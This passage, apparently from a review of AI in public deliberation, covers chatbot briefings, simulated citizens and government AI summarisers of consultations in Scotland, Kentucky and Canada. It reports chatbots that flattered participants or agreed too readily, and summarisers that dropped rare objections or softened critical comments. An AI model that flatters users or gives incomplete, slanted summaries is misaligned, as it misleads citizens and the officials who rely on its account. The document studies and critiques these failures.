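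Many people asked Flo who would pay for the project, which neither the briefing nor the city documents it was modeled on had covered. A city that ran such a trial before a consultation could add the missing facts to its material for everyone, including people who wouldn't think to ask.

Better memory made no detectable difference to the vote, but 97% of the video group and 95% of the readers approved the plan, which left hardly any room for one. Comments on newspaper coverage of the real project were almost entirely negative. People who stood to lose their parking spaces might have responded quite differently to the same briefing.

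Some participants also doubted the chatbots' neutrality. One compared them to a salesperson for the project, and eight complained without prompting that the chatbots flattered them or agreed too readily. Gustavo was meant to help people consider other views, so even occasional flattery is a defect. The study had no group without chatbots and tested memory before the conversations, so it cannot show whether participants learned anything from the chatbots.

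### Accepting a decision after losing

Some members of a group will usually lose the vote, however well the group deliberates. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by showing people the experiences behind other participants' opinions.

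Their experiment involved 181 American workers and three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. A random half spent 45 minutes talking about their lives and work with a voice interviewer based on GPT-4o. A second random division determined who saw a display that placed each interviewed person on a scale of support for the proposal, as estimated by GPT-4.1 from the interviews. Those who saw the display could listen to recordings of the people shown, and had to look at one supporter, one opponent and one person in between. Finally, everyone learned that the group had decided against their own view.

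Seeing the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary between people, so these are large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but this increase could be due to chance. Support for the policies did not change detectably. People felt they had learned more about the topics, but the researchers did not test their knowledge.

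These figures apply to people who saw the display without being interviewed. Among those who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more involved, so they took defeat harder. If that is right, asking citizens for their views at length may raise their expectations and make losing a vote more disappointing. The comparison also favoured the display, because people without it saw little beyond the result and a brief reason for it.

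The majority shown on the screen was not real, which is more troubling for popular oversight. The researchers wanted everyone to lose, so they selected which participants to display until the average opinion went against the user. This was a reasonable way to study losing, and the recordings were genuine, but it means trust rose in a result the organisers had fixed in advance. One participant suspected that the percentages were false, then dropped the suspicion after hearing their own recording. A government could use a similar display to make a manipulated consultation look honest. Citizens would need an independent count of all the responses, because moving stories from real people cannot show whether the total is right.

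### Reluctance to take part

People in these experiments had already agreed to take part. To find out how others might react to an invitation, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in organising a discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, assigned the task to AI, and the other three assigned it to people.

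Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) on a scale where the average answer was about 4. They also expected a lower-quality discussion, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both differences are clear but fairly small. Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise content and combine opinions, the tasks researchers often consider it best suited to. They were less wary of using it for fact-checking.

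The respondents judged short descriptions without taking part in a session. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and many said they liked the process. Taking part may therefore reduce the reluctance, but people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried a session.

Most of the reluctance came from people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI. Those with a favourable view of it were about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one. An AI-run assembly could therefore underrepresent people who are wary of AI, even if its members matched the population on age, region and education. The problem would be worst for an assembly on frontier AI regulation, because the people most worried about the subject would stay away. Organisers could reduce it by also selecting members on their attitudes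 to AI, or by offering a version run by people.

### Simulated citizens

Some researchers want AI to do some of the participants' work as well. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves time for human mediators but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. Other researchers hope to preview a public debate by simulating the whole population. Both ideas work only if the opinions the AI expresses match those of real people and change for similar reasons.

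Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six language models, including two from the GPT-6 family. They first gave one, GPT-6-sol, the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked it to answer eight policy questions from national surveys as each person would. Within demographic groups, its answers differed from those of real Koreans by 29 percentage points on average. The simulation matched the real surveys on which of two groups was more supportive in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

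Jang and colleagues then tried to reproduce a real Deliberative Poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the poll's first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

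| Share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After the discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

Every model ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it. All six models gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked them directly, so a lack of information does not explain the difference.

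In the researchers' other debates, simulated citizens answered each other's points, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. But in five of the six models, groups reached nearly the same final positions whether or not their members could see what the others had written. In the nuclear test, simulated citizens were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched.

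Real panel members spent three days with experts and moderators. The simulated ones had three rounds of text and profiles of only five facts, and the researchers switched off the models' ability to reason at length before answering. Richer profiles or more reasoning might improve the results. For now, a government that consulted simulated citizens about a reactor could easily get the opposite of the answer its real citizens would give.

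Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to consider. They could not test this, because the surveys they used recorded opinions but not reasons. The organisers of a human assembly could test it by generating a list of arguments beforehand, then checking which points raised by members were missing from the list.

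## Governments that use AI to summarise public input

Governments that consult real citizens can receive more comments than officials have time to read. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, as Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) note in *Consult Evaluation*. A public-input summariser makes it practical to process every response, but officials then depend on the software to learn what people wrote.

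### Where a comment can disappear

A typical summariser works in five steps. Suppose a Californian city proposes to cap rents in every building finished before 2005 and receives 1,000 comments. Twenty of them point out the plan's only serious legal defect, which is that the Costa-Hawkins act exempts the newer of these buildings from local rent control. The table shows what happens to those 20 comments as they pass through a summariser that makes small, plausible mistakes.

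| Step | What the software does | What happens to the 20 comments | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts each comment into separate points | Six writers mention the law only at the end of a long complaint about rents, and the software keeps only the complaint | 14 |
| Grouping | Puts points with similar meanings together | Nine join 150 comments that call the plan unfair to owners of newer buildings | 5 |
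| Labelling | Names each group | The large group becomes "Unfair to owners of newer buildings" and the small one "Legal questions" | 5 |
| Counting | Adds up the comments in each group | "Legal questions" comes near the bottom, with 0.5% of comments | 5 |
| Writing | Describes every group with at least 2% of comments | The summary omits "Legal questions" | 0 |

Councillors would read that some people thought the plan unfair to owners of newer buildings, but would not read that part of it was illegal. An accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because a summariser that lost these 20 comments and handled the other 980 perfectly would be 98% accurate.

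It is useful to know how many people want lower rents, but counting is a poor way to judge a comment that points out a legal defect, because the defect is just as serious if only one person notices it. Officials therefore need a list of every distinct objection, however rare, as well as the number of people who hold each common opinion.

People can miss rare comments too. Analysts conventionally read some of the responses to draw up a list of themes, then sort all the responses using that list. If they based the list on a random 50 of the 1,000 comments, there would be a 35% chance of missing all of the 20 rare ones. Software has an advantage here because it can look for themes in all 1,000.

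### What governments have tried

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced the broadest survey of government practice, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. Of these uses, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. The three most common types of tool were chatbots, translation tools, and tools that sort and summarise comments. The researchers found the cases through desk research, so the sample may not be typical.

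The reported benefits of summarisers are mostly time savings. *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the second chapter of the OECD study, gives the example of Cambridge, England, where council staff estimated that software halved the time they needed to analyse comments on a neighbourhood design code. The estimate does not measure the accuracy of the analysis. The OECD warns that these tools could silence minority views and that officials may trust them too much. It recommends measuring the impact of pilots before expanding them.

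Governments also do not have to act on public input, even when it is summarised better. In a 2023 survey cited by the OECD, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. According to the study, AI cannot fix the weak link between consultations and decisions.

### Consult in Scotland

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult and tested it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded through its online platform between December 2024 and February 2025.

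Consult first proposed themes for each question, and Scottish officials revised these themes over several rounds. A language model then assigned themes to each answer. Finally, six reviewers went through every answer and corrected the assigned themes, taking a median of 23 seconds per answer.

The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. To give credit for partly correct answers, Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score,

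F1 = 2 / (1/*P* + 1/*R*)

where *P* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. If a reviewer saw two themes in an answer and Consult found only one of them, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and the score is about 0.67. The average was 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

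Consult therefore seems to have done nearly as well as a second person. But the comparison may overstate its performance, because the Scottish reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. The team that built Consult also evaluated it.

Consult had a weakness with unusual comments that the overall scores do not show. Both Consult and the reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it gave a relevant reason that was not on the list of themes. Consult did this 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had.

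Not all of the 793 were new ideas. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. They later decided that Consult's original, longer list had included most of the missing themes. Many of these views were therefore lost when Consult and the officials shortened the list, before the software sorted any answers.

Makinson and colleagues, who consider the ranking of themes the main influence on policy recommendations, found that the reviewers' corrections barely changed it. This is reassuring about how the software handles common opinions, but the ranking would also barely change if the software missed every comment about a rare legal defect.

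The Scottish Government published revised proposals after the consultation. It had also talked to interested groups directly, so the revisions are not evidence that Consult's analysis changed a decision.

### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, asked residents what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Residents could post ideas and vote on other people's between 14 February and 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants. Sensemaker, a Google tool that runs on the company's Gemini models, then grouped the ideas and measured how much agreement each had attracted.

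Nearly 8,000 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and more than a million votes, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the tool. The number of participants was about a tenth of Bowling Green's population. The head of the county government told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting on a contested topic draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

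Voting was valuable in Bowling Green because residents could state directly whether they agreed with an idea. In the Scottish test, software had to work out how common each view was from what people wrote. A mistake in grouping could still hide an idea, but it would not change the votes. Voting also gave unusual ideas a chance to win support from people who had not thought of them.

There is less evidence about the accuracy of the written report. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives two main measures of success, which are the 28 days of work saved and the 83% of surveyed residents who expect the report to lead to a better plan. A fluent but incomplete report could also save time and gain residents' confidence.

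Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) records that the tool sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Volunteers in eight groups also met monthly and wrote reports, which a consultancy and a steering committee worked to combine. These extra human steps are a useful check, but they make it hard to tell whether any project is in the plan because of the AI report.

### Canada's consultation and its critics

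The most closely examined case is Canada's October 2025 consultation on its national AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), published by ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, reports about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants. The department sorted the responses with four language models: Cohere's Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Staff checked the work at several stages and aimed for at least 90% success in categorising responses. They then wrote the report, taking some passages directly from the AI output.

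A 90% success rate would allow 100 mistakes in the constructed set of 1,000 comments, five times the number that mention the legal defect.

ISED also published the original comments, which let outsiders check its summary. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries of two topics, each six sentences long, with 2,496 comments on education and 2,757 on safety and public trust. Software turned each comment and each summary sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A comment's coverage score is

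*c* = max cos(*e*, *s*)

where *e* stands for the comment, *s* for a summary sentence and cos for a measure of how similar two texts are. The formula takes the highest value among the six sentences, so a comment scores well if at least one sentence resembles it.

The average score was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. When Mahajan replaced the summary with six randomly chosen comments, the averages rose to 0.57 and 0.58. The official summaries therefore resembled the comments less than the random selections did. Part of this gap may exist because comments resemble each other in tone and a single comment can contain several ideas.

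Mahajan counts a comment as "excluded" if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this definition, 16.9% of education comments and 15.3% of trust comments are excluded. But these totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line, however good the summary is. The differences between groups of comments are more informative.

| Topic | Group of comments | Number | Share "excluded" |
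|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 79% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 1% |
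| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries favoured supporters of AI over critics. The table mostly fits that conclusion, with two exceptions. Hardly any sceptics of AI in education were "excluded", while half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation were, even though the official summary on trust begins with transparency and accountability. The measure can evidently give low scores to comments whose main point is in the summary, and it gives lower scores to short comments. Mahajan accepts that a low score is a reason to investigate and does not prove that a view is missing.

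One sentence in the education summary presented opposition to a policy as advice on how to carry it out. It reported that people "emphasized" critical thinking over narrow technical training. According to Mahajan's analysis, which relied on GPT-4o-mini, people who wrote the most similar comments wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI training altogether.

The audit cannot show that AI caused these gaps, because staff edited the report and there was no summary written entirely by people to compare it with. Civil servants also have reasons to soften criticism of their minister's plans. Michael Geist, a law professor, complained on his blog that the government's summary played down urgency and presented hard choices as balanced ones (Geist, 2026), but officials could have done this without AI. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same comments to human analysts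 and several current models, then asking independent readers which objections each summary left out.

ISED stated that it was considering the main recommendations as it drafted the strategy. That does not establish that the comments changed any decision.

### Four safeguards

These cases suggest that a trustworthy summary should be faithful to the comments, preserve disagreement, let readers trace each claim to the original comments, and give participants a way to contest it. None of the three deployments clearly meets all four requirements.

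| Safeguard | Consult in Scotland | Bowling Green | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reviewers checked how Consult sorted every answer | Main published results cover time saved and public confidence | Staff checks, then an outside audit that found possible gaps |
| Preserved disagreement | Good for common themes, weak for unusual ones | Votes for and against each idea | General descriptions without counts |
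| Traceability | Officials saw each answer beside its themes | The public report counts the ideas under each topic | Original comments public, but not linked to sentences in the summary |
| Right to contest | No procedure in the evaluation | Residents voted on ideas before the tool wrote the report | No procedure in the official report |

Canada deserves credit for publishing the comments, without which Mahajan could not have done the audit. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the news site BetaKit, also used them to count how often people mentioned each topic, and found that the public was divided. But critics needed more than the comments to check the government's method. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* objected that the government had not disclosed its prompts, its criteria for classifying comments or its procedures for human review.

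The right to contest a summary is the least developed safeguard. The OECD recommends clear ways for citizens to seek redress, and Mahajan has built a tool that lets participants check whether a summary represents their submission. A government could publish a draft summary, show each participant which sentence is supposed to cover her comment, and give her two weeks to object. There is some evidence that this would help. In the Habermas Machine experiments, critiques increased the weight of minority views in the revised statements.

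Governments could also test fidelity directly by adding a few invented comments that raise a rare but serious objection, checking whether the objection reaches the summary, and then removing the comments. This would show whether the AI omits such objections, which is the most important failure in the constructed example and one that an average accuracy score can hide.

### When officials stop reading

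In the conventional method, analysts read every response, even if they worked for a contractor. Defenders of these tools can point out that most ministers and senior officials did not, but any of the analysts could have recognised a legal defect and alerted a lawyer. If nobody reads the comments, that chance disappears, and the hollowing-out argument applies to officials as well as voters.

This is a practical danger because the Scottish reviewers said they would prefer not to check every answer. In 2025 the UK government planned to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Officials would still review the themes and could search the answers on a dashboard.

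Checking every answer may be more feasible than it sounds. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds each, reviewing 100,000 answers would take about 640 hours, or a month of full-time work for four people. The real figure would be higher because some answers are long, but this is still a modest amount of work for a major law. Reviewers would also have to stay alert, since people who approve thousands of correct suggestions may stop noticing the wrong ones.

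Where full checking is impractical, officials should read all the answers that the software marks as "Other" or "No Reason Given", along with those least similar to the summary, rather than rely on a small random sample. The Scottish and Canadian evidence suggests that the views a summary omits are concentrated in these answers. Officials could also have a second model list every distinct legal or factual objection, with a link to each comment that raises it. In the rent-control example, a city lawyer with that list would need to open only one of the 20 comments to discover the problem.
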